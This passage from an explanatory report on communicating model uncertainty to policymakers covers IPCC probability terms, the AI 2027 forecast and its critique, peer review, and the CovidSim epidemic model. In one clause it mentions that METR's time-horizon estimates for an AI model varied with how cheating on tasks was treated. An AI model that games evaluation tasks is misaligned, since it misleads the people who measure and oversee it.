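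Readers who are given scenarios without probabilities will often supply their own. According to Taylor, Goodhart has pointed out that when the number of scenarios is odd, people may wrongly take the middle one as central. Other readers may give every scenario equal weight. For the Bank's three scenarios in April, equal weights would have implied average inflation of 3.9% in the second quarter of 2027. Giving scenario C a weight of 5% and splitting the rest between A and B implies 3.2%. Taylor suggests that the Bank publish some guidance on probabilities with its scenarios. The Bank would have to say what range of outcomes each scenario represents, because there is practically no chance that inflation will follow any one path exactly.

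The committee has the same problem as the hospital. The Bank of England said in July that policymakers' preferred interest rate is likely to depend on how likely they think each path is. A member who wants to minimize the average squared miss from the 2% target should respond to average inflation across the paths, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. On July's figures for the third quarter of 2027, a member who gives the central projection a probability of 80% and each scenario 10% expects inflation of 2.7%. One who gives the adverse scenario 40%, the central projection 50% and the milder scenario 10% expects 3.2%, an overshoot about 60% larger. In July six members voted to hold rates and three to raise them. Members can differ for other reasons, but publishing their probabilities would show how much of the disagreement was about likelihood.

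Scenarios without probabilities are enough when one option is best in all of them, as with some of Lima's water projects, or when people only want to know how the Bank would react to an event. But such scenarios are a poor basis for deciding how much to pay for protection.

### Words for probability and confidence

Using words as a compromise between giving a number and saying nothing can hide disagreement about the odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

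The IPCC tries to prevent misreadings of its probability terms by defining them. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 people read sentences from IPCC reports and said what probabilities they conveyed. Their answers often differed from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them, and the differences were related to their views on climate change.

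*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so a minister may take "very likely" as a much weaker warning than scientists meant to give. Putting the numbers beside the words in each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning. This adds only a few words, so there is little reason not to do it.

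The IPCC has a second scale, for confidence, which runs from very low to very high. It reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the evidence agrees. "Low confidence" therefore means that the grounds for a statement are weak. The event itself could still be quite probable.

The 2021 report needs both scales to describe sea level rise. Under very high emissions, it gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, compared with the average for 1995–2014. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets might collapse. The likely range is probably enough for someone planning a car park beside a beach, but someone planning a nuclear power station there needs the 2-metre warning, which they would have missed if the IPCC had published only a range.

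### No more precise than the evidence

The IPCC's separate treatment of the 2-metre rise follows a rule that a statement should be no more precise than its evidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) turned this into a series of steps in the guidance note they wrote for IPCC authors. In slightly simplified form, an author can:

1. describe the evidence and how far it agrees, without a number, if scientists barely understand the process;
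2. give the direction of a change, if they know that much;
3. give its order of magnitude;
4. give a range;
5. give the probability of a particular outcome or range;
6. give a full probability distribution.

Authors should go as far down the list as the evidence allows and no further. If the engineers at the dump can defend a 90% interval, saying only that damage "may occur" is too vague. But a mean of "26.6 million" is too precise for a briefing, because it depends heavily on leaks that would cost more than 100 million dollars, and the engineers know very little about such leaks.

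The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only the first items on the list. It says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically, but it doesn't give the likelihood of each. This is defensible because the report has to represent people who disagree as much as AI forecasters do, and a single set of probabilities would suggest that they agree.

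However, it leaves a minister in the same position as the hospital. She knows that rapid progress is possible, but not whether to spend a twentieth of her budget or half of it on preparing. She may well settle on the future that requires the least of her, like the mayor in Ord's story about the volcano. Without claiming a consensus, a report like this could also publish the probabilities that several named forecasters give to each future and show how far apart they are. It would then be reporting what experts believe, for which there is good evidence.

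### The same projection written badly and well

Suppose a minister has to decide whether to give the city the 20 million dollars for its seal. The engineers might write:

> We project damage of $10 million from the dump, subject to considerable uncertainty (90% confidence interval: $1–100 million).

The minister will probably compare 10 million with 20 million and refuse. She may take the brackets for a technical formality, and "considerable uncertainty" gives her a respectable reason to wait for more research. If the engineers are keen to get the money, they might write this instead:

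> The dump could cause up to $100 million of damage.

Now she thinks that 100 million is the worst case, and perhaps quite likely. Teigen and colleagues have found that people use "can" for the most extreme value in a forecast, even when it is improbable, so a reader can't tell from "could" that the chance is small. She might agree to pay 60 million, which would be too much on the engineers' own figures. A bill for 200 million would also surprise her.

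A better version is longer:

> We advise paying $20 million to seal the dump, but the decision is close. We estimate a 70% or so chance that leaving the dump unsealed would cause less than $20 million in damage. But there is also about a 1 in 20 chance of damage above $100 million, which raises the average cost above $20 million. We know little about how bad the largest leaks could be. If the damage could never exceed $100 million, the seal would barely be worth its price. These figures already take account of the city's earlier leaks. If sealing can safely wait, test wells might change our advice and would be worth up to about $6 million.

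This leaves out the median because the decision does not depend on it. It includes the sentence about earlier leaks because taking those records into account could reverse the advice if the engineers had not already done so. The minister can see that the argument for the seal rests on a few very expensive leaks, and she can ask what evidence there is for them. She also knows before she signs that there is about a 70% chance the seal will cost more than the damage it prevents.

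## Who should review a very uncertain model

The minister can't tell from the engineers' longer note whether they made a mistake in their code, so someone else has to check. That could be a journal's reviewers, experts hired by the funder, an official committee, or a stranger on the internet who chooses to look.

### Four kinds of review

| Kind of review | Who chooses the reviewers | What they see | Time | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
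|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal peer review | An editor independent of the authors | The manuscript, sometimes data and code | Months, sometimes over a year | Weak methods, claims that go beyond the evidence | Coding errors, and many flaws in the text too |
| Review commissioned by the funder | The funder, or the institution that owns the model | Whatever the funder shows them, including internal systems | Weeks to months | Problems with tools and procedures that outsiders can't see | Anything outside the question the funder asked |
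| Official committee | A public body, often from nominations | Drafts and the published literature | Years | Claims that other evidence contradicts | Very recent results, details buried in long chapters |
| Open criticism | Nobody, since critics choose themselves | Whatever the authors publish | Days to years, or never | Errors in code and graphs, if a critic is determined | Anything in a model that attracts no attention |

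Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested journal review directly in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Some of them then received training, which helped only slightly, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

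An editor who sends a paper to three such reviewers should expect them to miss at least three of the nine errors. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of spotting each error, all three would miss a given error 36% of the time. They would probably miss more than that, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws. The trial may be a little unfair to them, since someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for more. But an author can't assume that a paper is sound because it passed review.

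Reviewers hired by an institution can see much more than journal reviewers can. Ben Bernanke took about nine months to review the Bank of England's forecasting and had access to its staff and systems. He reported that out-of-date software was making the staff's work harder, which a journal reviewer couldn't have learned from a published forecast. The danger is that a client will hire people who are likely to be lenient. Bernanke and the panel that reviewed nuclear winter for the Pentagon weren't especially lenient, but both clients chose people with reputations to protect.

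The IPCC's procedure is the most elaborate. Experts comment on a first draft, and anyone can apply to take part by declaring relevant expertise. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft, and governments approve the summary line by line. The authors must answer every comment, review editors check that they have, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers. Its 2021 report on climate science drew more than 78,000 comments and took over three years from the selection of authors to approval.

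Even a review with published comments can fail. The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors left the date in, and the IPCC admitted the mistake only in 2010. The InterAcademy Council, which examined the IPCC's procedures that year, concluded that the authors had not adequately considered some of the comments. Publishing the comments at least let outsiders find out what had gone wrong.

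The best-documented example of open criticism in AI forecasting concerns AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and others. They said that hundreds of people, including Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed it before publication, although some saw only parts of it. They chose the reviewers themselves, and no editor could block publication.

### How the 2025 model produced its dates

In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built two simulations in *Timelines Forecast* to show that this was plausible. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run as 30 agents for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

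The simpler simulation extends METR's time horizon, in this case the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and at first doubles every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, or 20,000 hours, while Nikola Jurkovic thought about 250 hours would do. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, n doublings take

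4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

Lifland's target is about 16 doublings away, which would take 73 months at a steady pace or 37 on the accelerating curve. Jurkovic's target is 10 doublings away, which would take 45 months at a steady pace or 29 on the accelerating curve. The simulation then adds a few months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the public does. It also shortens the time on every curve, because AI should speed up AI research. The simulation runs thousands of times, with inputs drawn from the ranges each forecaster chose.

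Lifland gives more weight to the second simulation, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling huge codebases and working without constant feedback. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months, and those of the forecasting group FutureSearch to about 75. For the feedback gap alone, Lifland estimated 6 months and FutureSearch 18.

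The table gives the median year for a superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
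| Time horizon, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | None | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | None | None |

FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* calls the method "clever" and prefers it to forecasts from intuition alone, yet FutureSearch's median was about five years later than Jurkovic's because its forecasters used different numbers. The AI 2027 story was also more aggressive than its authors' overall forecasts. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median later moved to 2028.

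### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of AI 2027 that was almost as long as the forecast. He had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so he read the code.

He mainly criticized the accelerating curve. Because each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028. A Reddit user had tested the effect of this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026. It changed so little because starting 60 billion times lower requires another 36 doublings, which would take 13 years at a steady pace but add only 8 months on the accelerating curve.

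Lifland replied that if the starting point is so low, the forecaster should also change the probability of that curve, because the argument for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. Someone who can do a one-year project can probably do a two-year one, whereas a day-long task may need skills that an hour-long task doesn't. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why the shortening should be 10%, and the original model included no uncertainty in that figure. Lifland's target is 37 months away with a shortening of 10%, 51 months with 5%, and 28 months with 15%.

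METR's graph had 11 points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well, so the historical data could not be used to tell which was right. One curve predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

His second complaint was that people had set important inputs by hand. The write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and concluded that AI would reach the target score in 2026. The simulation didn't use that result. Lifland had entered a range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic one from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the curve had "informed" these ranges and agreed to make this clear. (titotal had first called the write-up's treatment of this a falsehood. He withdrew the word and apologized after finding the ranges in one of its tables.)

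The critique by titotal was less convincing about the curve itself. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, and he showed that a curve fitted without this assumption had almost levelled off already, at about the current best score of 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic answered that solutions scoring 1.0 already existed, so a ceiling below that made no sense.

The third problem was a graph that the authors had used to publicize the forecast. In its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%. The graph also showed one AI model at twice its measured time horizon and left out the two earliest ones, which made the fit look better. The curve did not come from the simulation. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough idea, but members of the team had publicly compared new AI models with it and described the results as consistent with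 their prediction.

Other people examined the code before titotal did and found fewer problems. One of them says in *The practical value of flawed models* that he found the accelerating curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero, but that he missed much of what was wrong with it and several other problems.

### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid him a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model. They also agreed that they should have explained better that the RE-Bench dates were set by hand and that even the "exponential" curve accelerated once AI began to help with research. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, which relied on companies releasing models sooner after training than they used to. As titotal had pointed out, the shorter delay would make past progress look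 faster than it was.

They rejected the claim that the model was worthless. They said a forecast of advanced AI has to include factors for which nobody has good data, so someone must estimate them by intuition. They thought their model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let other people see the reasoning and improve on it. titotal's critique is some evidence for this, because he could not have written it about a forecaster who gave only a date, such as 2028.

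One reader still objected that the technical presentation had blurred two very different kinds of evidence, trends in data and the intuitions of people who had previously predicted AI well. He gave those intuitions some weight, but argued that being the best available forecast didn't excuse the blurring, because the best forecast may still not be good enough. Lifland accepted part of this. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared it would lead people to dismiss the work, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025 a disclaimer appeared near the top of the forecast, stating that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

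The authors later rejected most of his criticisms in a longer defence, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The summary in AI Futures Notes compares AI 2027 to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting its course. It argues that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is probably true for a forecaster who knows which parts of the model are guesses, but perhaps not for a reader who sees pages of equations and takes the guesses for findings.

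### What the revisions and the grading show

Lifland had already revised both simulations in May, before titotal published, though the changes reached the website only in June. The new medians were February 2029 and March 2030, which were 18 and 15 months later than before. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which by itself added 13 months to one median and 8 to the other. In an appendix to *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland credits another reader, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes.

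The revised simulations still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. The original time-horizon simulation, whose median was August 2027, had given a chance of more than half. An official who would start preparing at a 10% chance had no reason to change her plans, but an official waiting for better than even odds had a reason to change hers if she relied on that simulation. Both new medians were well inside the original 80% intervals, so people who had used the whole range had less to correct than people who had remembered only "2027".

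Another correction came in December. The authors disclosed a bug in the code that calculated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 today and will multiply it by 8.5 at the end. The authors meant to make the *extra* speed, 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, grow exponentially. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been

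1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.87.

The code left out the subtraction and calculated 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1), or about 3.06. This brought the median forward by about nine months.

titotal had found a symptom of this bug without recognizing it. He ran the speed-up equation backwards and got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which implied that research had become some 66% faster since then. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3 and 30%. titotal concluded that the equation was a bad choice. In fact the intended equation can never give a multiplier below 1, however far back one runs it, so most of the mismatch would have disappeared if the code had been right. In their first reply, the authors said they had not had time to look closely at this part of his critique.

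They replaced both simulations with a new model at the end of December. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures, taken together, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything in the scenario moved at that pace from April 2025 onward, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028, a year later than predicted.

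That is a respectable result for such a detailed story, but the authors graded their own work, and some of the grades depended on judgement. One low score was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published its study of how AI affected programmers' speed. In a comment, the graders at Second Thoughts attributed the low score mostly to this revised estimate, and much less to slow growth. They added that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

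The grading is also weak evidence on whether titotal was right about the curve. In the first year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 6.3 if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months and by 7.7 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After three years, the factors are 256 and about 40,000. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, and that range was much too wide to distinguish the two curves at that stage.

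### Cowen's demand and Mowshowitz's answer

In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof of a point he had been making for years, that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". He called titotal's post excellent and dismissed the authors' first reply as a "not very good non-response".

The call for formal modelling is odd because AI 2027 already had a formal model, and part of the problem was that its formality made intuitive estimates look more solid than they were. The call for peer review deserves more attention.

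Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought it was absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He considers traditional peer review completely broken and thinks review should work the way it did here. The authors published their work, a qualified stranger criticized it in detail, and they admitted mistakes and paid him.

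Mowshowitz agreed with titotal that the inputs needed more uncertainty and that the gaps in the second simulation were mostly guesses, but he thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. A physicist can decline to publish until the evidence is good, while people who have to decide what to do about AI must act on some estimate, even if it is only a hunch. He also thought modellers need to justify a choice only if it affects the result. That rule is sensible, and it counts against the original model's 10% shortening, which affected the result a great deal.

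A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that reviewers normally see a paper *before* publication. That order matters because most people who will ever read AI 2027 read the uncorrected version. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and far fewer are likely to have read a long technical critique two months later. The same reader listed other protections that a forum debate doesn't enforce, such as conflict-of-interest statements and strict version control. Version control would have helped, since Lifland changed the forecast on the website before announcing the change.

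A journal's editor chooses reviewers independently of the authors and decides whether the authors' changes are good enough, whereas authors on a forum can choose which criticisms to answer. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered many of titotal's criticisms, including some awkward ones, but set aside the section on research speed-ups. An editor could have refused to publish until they dealt with it, and they might then have found the nine-month bug in June instead of by December.

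### What would have worked better

Open criticism was very good at finding errors. Within about two months, unpaid readers had found a misleading graph, a poorly explained step in the method, a curve that hardly changed when its starting point did, and a poor treatment of diminishing returns. Judging by the trial with planted errors, two or three journal reviewers would probably have missed some of these. They would also have needed to run the code, which many reviewers never do.

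But AI 2027 got this attention because it was famous. titotal says he looked at it only because it kept spreading, and a reader like him may never see a forecast that goes straight to a ministry without going viral. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the blogger dynomight estimates that forming a technical opinion worth having would take at least a couple of weeks, and declines to offer one.

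The delay from journal review would also have been a serious drawback. If review had taken a year, the starting time horizon would have been more than two doublings out of date before anyone read the forecast. Some delay might have been worthwhile, since a good editor would probably have asked for the disclaimer about intuition and a test of how the date changed with the shape of the curve. One critic who worked through the code thought the authors should have published such tests at the start. Lifland replied that more rigour would have taken much longer and probably led to similar conclusions about 2027.

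For a model like this, a funder could get most of the benefit of both methods by paying two or three people to review it for a couple of weeks before release. At least one should be someone the authors would not have picked, perhaps someone a known critic recommends. The reviewers should run the code, change each important input, and check every public graph against the output. The simulation was only about 300 lines long, so this would have been manageable. Hundreds of informal readers are a poor substitute if none of them is assigned to check the code. The funder should publish the reviewers' reports with the authors' answers, as the IPCC does, and the authors should release enough for strangers to continue the work.

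### What no reviewer could settle

A perfect review in April 2025 would still have left the date very uncertain. A reviewer could have shown that the forecast depended on whether doublings would get faster, but could not have known whether they would. She also could not have chosen between Lifland's target of 20,000 hours and Jurkovic's of 250. Nobody had seen a system that could do a company's real research programming, so both were guessing how well a system would have to do on METR's tasks before it could do that work. METR's tasks are mostly well specified and easy to score, and real research programming often isn't.

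Reviewers would probably also have disagreed about whether to publish a median. One of Lifland's critics thinks that a forecaster who can't say why an input should be 40 rather than 50 should run the calculation with both, which would produce a range of medians, each with its own interval. Lifland agrees that nobody can estimate these inputs precisely, but thinks the model is still useful because it gives people a framework for thinking about the question and shows them how he reached his view. An editor could have made Lifland change the format, but checking the model would not show whether he or his critic is right.

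## What modellers should publish for funders and policymakers

Reviewers can check a model only if its makers publish enough of it. Officials who act on the model also need some facts that reviewers don't. The engineers at the leaking chemical dump could fit most of these facts on one page. Some details in the table are invented.

| What to publish | At the dump | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
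| The decision | Whether to pay $20 million for a seal | Notice when someone reuses the estimate for another purpose |
| The source of each input | Tonnes stored: measured. Harm per tonne: elicited from two toxicologists. Chance of a burst: guessed | Challenge the weakest numbers first |
| The inputs that drive the spread | The amount leaked accounts for 80% of the variance | Pay for the right research |
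| Code and data | The spreadsheet | Check the arithmetic and try other inputs |
| What the model leaves out | Falling house prices near the reservoir | Ask whether it could reverse the advice |
| Earlier versions and errors | Last year's median was $4 million, because of a misread gauge | Guess how far the next version might move |
| Who paid | A company that sells seals | Decide how much independent checking to buy |
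| What would change the result | What the test wells would have to show | Know in advance what new evidence will mean |

Modellers should say which inputs are guesses, because readers tend to assume that inputs were measured unless told otherwise. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a British transport policy model that depends on a guess about how many passengers each car will carry in three decades' time. A minister who sees this number labelled as a guess can ask how other values would change the results, but she probably won't ask if it appears unlabelled in a table beside traffic counts.

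A list of the inputs that cause the spread in a projection can be more useful than hundreds of pages of documentation. The US Department of Energy assessed the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain with 286 linked models and thousands of inputs, because regulators wanted a prediction covering a million years. One important input, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Saltelli and colleagues think this made the size of the model irrelevant.

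They also describe a model of shoreline erosion that the US Army Corps of Engineers used to justify beach projects. They say the model could not realistically predict how waves wear away a beach and was easy to manipulate. A fairer assessment would have considered extreme storms, which cause most erosion. If the modellers had stated in one sentence that the model left out storms, funders would have known to ask about them.

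Other modellers need these facts too. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) warns that information about uncertainty can disappear when one model's output becomes another's input. If the engineers send the city's budget office only the figure of $10 million, the office will enter it in its own model as a known value. The paper also says that parties to a debate often each have their own model and don't share the specifications, which makes a proper comparison impossible.

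The last item in the table is easy to overlook. Suppose, as before, that test wells would remove half of the variance in the logarithm of the damage. The mean would then be

median × e^(0.98/2) ≈ 1.63 × median,

so the city should pay $20 million for the seal only if the wells put the median above about $12 million. If they confirm the present median of $10 million exactly, the mean falls from 26.6 million to about 16.3 million, because a narrower distribution makes enormous damage less likely, and the engineers should withdraw their advice. A minister who hadn't heard this in advance might suspect the engineers of changing their advice to please somebody.

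### CovidSim

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if nobody acted to prevent them. It also projected that milder measures would slow the epidemic, but that patients would still need at least eight times as many hospital beds as the country could provide. The report helped persuade the British government to try to suppress the virus, and a national lockdown began a week later.

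Nobody outside the Imperial group could read the code of the model, now called CovidSim. Ferguson said he had written the thousands of lines of undocumented code more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. In late April Imperial released a version that software engineers had helped to tidy. Programmers soon criticised its quality, and some found that running it twice with the same settings could give different answers.

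Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the released code and by early June had reproduced Report 9's main results, with differences mostly under 5%. A team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań later got exactly the published numbers from the original code, but only on one cloud computing service and not on a Linux machine. These checks made it very unlikely that Imperial had misreported its results or that the results were an accident of faulty code, but they could not show whether the inputs were right.

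The same team tested CovidSim's inputs in a study published in February 2021. The model had 940 inputs, many irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from Imperial, the team tried varying 60 and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a plausible range and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined social distancing, school and university closures, isolation of suspected cases and household quarantine. Distancing and closures started when weekly intensive care admissions rose above one threshold and stopped when they fell below another.

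| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People infected by each case at the start (R₀) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly admissions that start and stop the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average relative spread of projected deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of the variance from three inputs | About 50% | About 67% |

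Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and amplification is the relative spread of the output divided by that of the inputs. In the stricter scenario, CovidSim's amplification is 0.610 / 0.195, or about 3.1, which the team described as amplifying the uncertainty by 300%. A model that simply multiplied eight or nine unrelated inputs with that spread would amplify it about as much, so the figure is weak evidence that CovidSim is unusually fragile. It is still a good reason to publish a range.

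For the stricter scenario, Report 9 had given a total of 8,700 deaths. The team's average was almost twice that, with a small chance of five or six times as many, and only about a 1 in 6 chance of a total as low as the report's. Even these wider ranges did not fit the deaths that Britain recorded. The stricter scenario gave far too few, and in both the epidemic started too slowly, probably because the virus had arrived earlier than the modellers assumed. Varying the 19 inputs could not correct that. (These runs were projections, and Report 9's authors had not claimed that they would match the coming months.)

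The three most important inputs were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how far social distancing reduced contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms began to isolate. The first mattered mainly at the beginning.

### What came too late

Earlier disclosure would probably not have changed the decision to lock down. Report 9 gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths if nobody acted, but Saltelli and colleagues rightly complain that it came from varying a single input. They think a figure like 510,000 suggests more precision than the modellers had. Still, a government that would act to prevent 410,000 deaths would also act to prevent 550,000, and a projected eightfold shortage of beds leaves a lot of room for error. The government also did not have to rely on Imperial alone, because other British groups were modelling the effects of such measures.

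The ranking of inputs would have been more useful in March, because a government has some control over two of the three. Ministers learned 11 months later how much the model's results depended on the delay before isolation. If they had known in March, they would have had a strong reason to work on shortening that delay.

The range would also have helped anyone planning beyond the first weeks. In the looser scenario, a single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. When the runs allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the same model could reach that number in less than 200 days. A hospital manager who saw only the single run might have thought she had well over a year to prepare.

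Nobody could have done the full study in a week, because it took thousands of runs on a supercomputer. But Imperial could have published a list of the inputs it had guessed and rerun the model with high and low values for the few it thought most important. That might have missed one of the three, but it would still have been much better than varying R₀ alone.

### What four standards require

The *AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is a guide for British civil servants, first published in 2015 after an official review of the government's models. The current edition uses "shall" for absolute requirements and "should" for rules that analysts can break if they explain why. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist. A panel of 46 modellers and users of models scored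 the draft items from 1 to 10, and those averaging at least 8 went straight onto the list.

In their June 2020 manifesto in *Nature*, Saltelli and colleagues set out five principles, on assumptions, complexity, framing, consequences and ignorance. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) described "reasoning transparency" for Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. He wants writers to open with their main conclusions, identify the considerations that matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it.

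| Standard | Inputs and uncertainty | Code and data | Who can insist on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Analysis Function | Analysts should log each assumption, its effect and reliability, and who made it and approved it | Departments may publish them | The official who approves the work |
| Pollett and colleagues | Authors state their assumptions and explain the uncertainty of the results | Authors share them or explain why not | Journals that adopt the checklist |
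| Saltelli and colleagues | Modellers vary everything uncertain at once and publish what happens | No specific rule | Anyone who uses a model |
| Muehlhauser | Writers state their confidence in each major claim | Readers should be able to find out whether they can get the data | A funder choosing what to trust |

The AQuA Book has the strictest rules on responsibility. Someone independent of the analyst has to check every piece of work, and a department that hires outsiders remains accountable for meeting the rules. Most of the paperwork goes to officials, but departments should publish a yearly list of their "business-critical" models, those where a mistake could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. They can leave a model off for reasons such as national security, commercial interests and policy still under development.

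EPIFORGE is more useful to outsiders because it asks for the origin of the data, a comparison with a simple benchmark, a time-stamped version of the results, and a plain-language summary of the uncertainty. Its 19 items don't include who paid for the work or what evidence would change the result. They also wouldn't have forced Imperial to release its code in March 2020, since an explanation for withholding it would have been enough, and Ferguson gave one.

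The manifesto comes closest to providing what CovidSim lacked. Modellers who vary only one input can miss most of the uncertainty. When three of the manifesto's authors varied population growth, the spread of irrigation and the formula connecting them, estimates of the area of land irrigated in future differed more than fivefold.

Muehlhauser points out that many scientific papers say little about how confident their authors are in each claim, or cite whole books without a page number. His advice on avoiding these problems would have helped readers of AI 2027 separate trends from guesses, but a writer who follows it can still have a bug in the code.

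### Whether people comply

There is little direct evidence that any of these standards has improved a decision. The best evidence that checklists work comes from the reporting of clinical trials and reviews of medical research. Pollett and colleagues report that many journals in those fields require authors to complete a checklist, and that this has demonstrably improved what they report. Epidemic forecasters had no such checklist before EPIFORGE, and an earlier review of Zika forecasts found that they varied in how easily others could reproduce them and in how they treated uncertainty.

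Saltelli and colleagues say that the older guidelines for modelling infectious diseases "have not been widely adopted". Their own manifesto attracted about 1,000 supportive tweets and some criticism, according to UOC (2020), a Catalan university where Saltelli held a position. The tweets are evidence of interest, but they don't show that modellers are running sensitivity analyses.

The British record is mixed. The Government Analysis Function mentions a team at the tax authority that independently reviews a sample of its most important models. It also mentions that, about eight years after the guide's first edition, the Department for Education miscalculated schools' funding allocations for 2024–25 and its own checks missed the error. The department then commissioned an outside review and published it. The rules did not prevent the mistake, but the openness they encourage may have helped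 others learn from it.

Open Philanthropy used to publish a detailed account of most grants, but later announced that it would no longer do so by default. It still wanted to share its reasoning, but decided that it should not aim to explain every decision almost in full.

These cases suggest that standards work best when someone can reject work that ignores them, as a medical journal can. A funder can also reject such work until it has paid the last instalment.

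### The American rule on missing information

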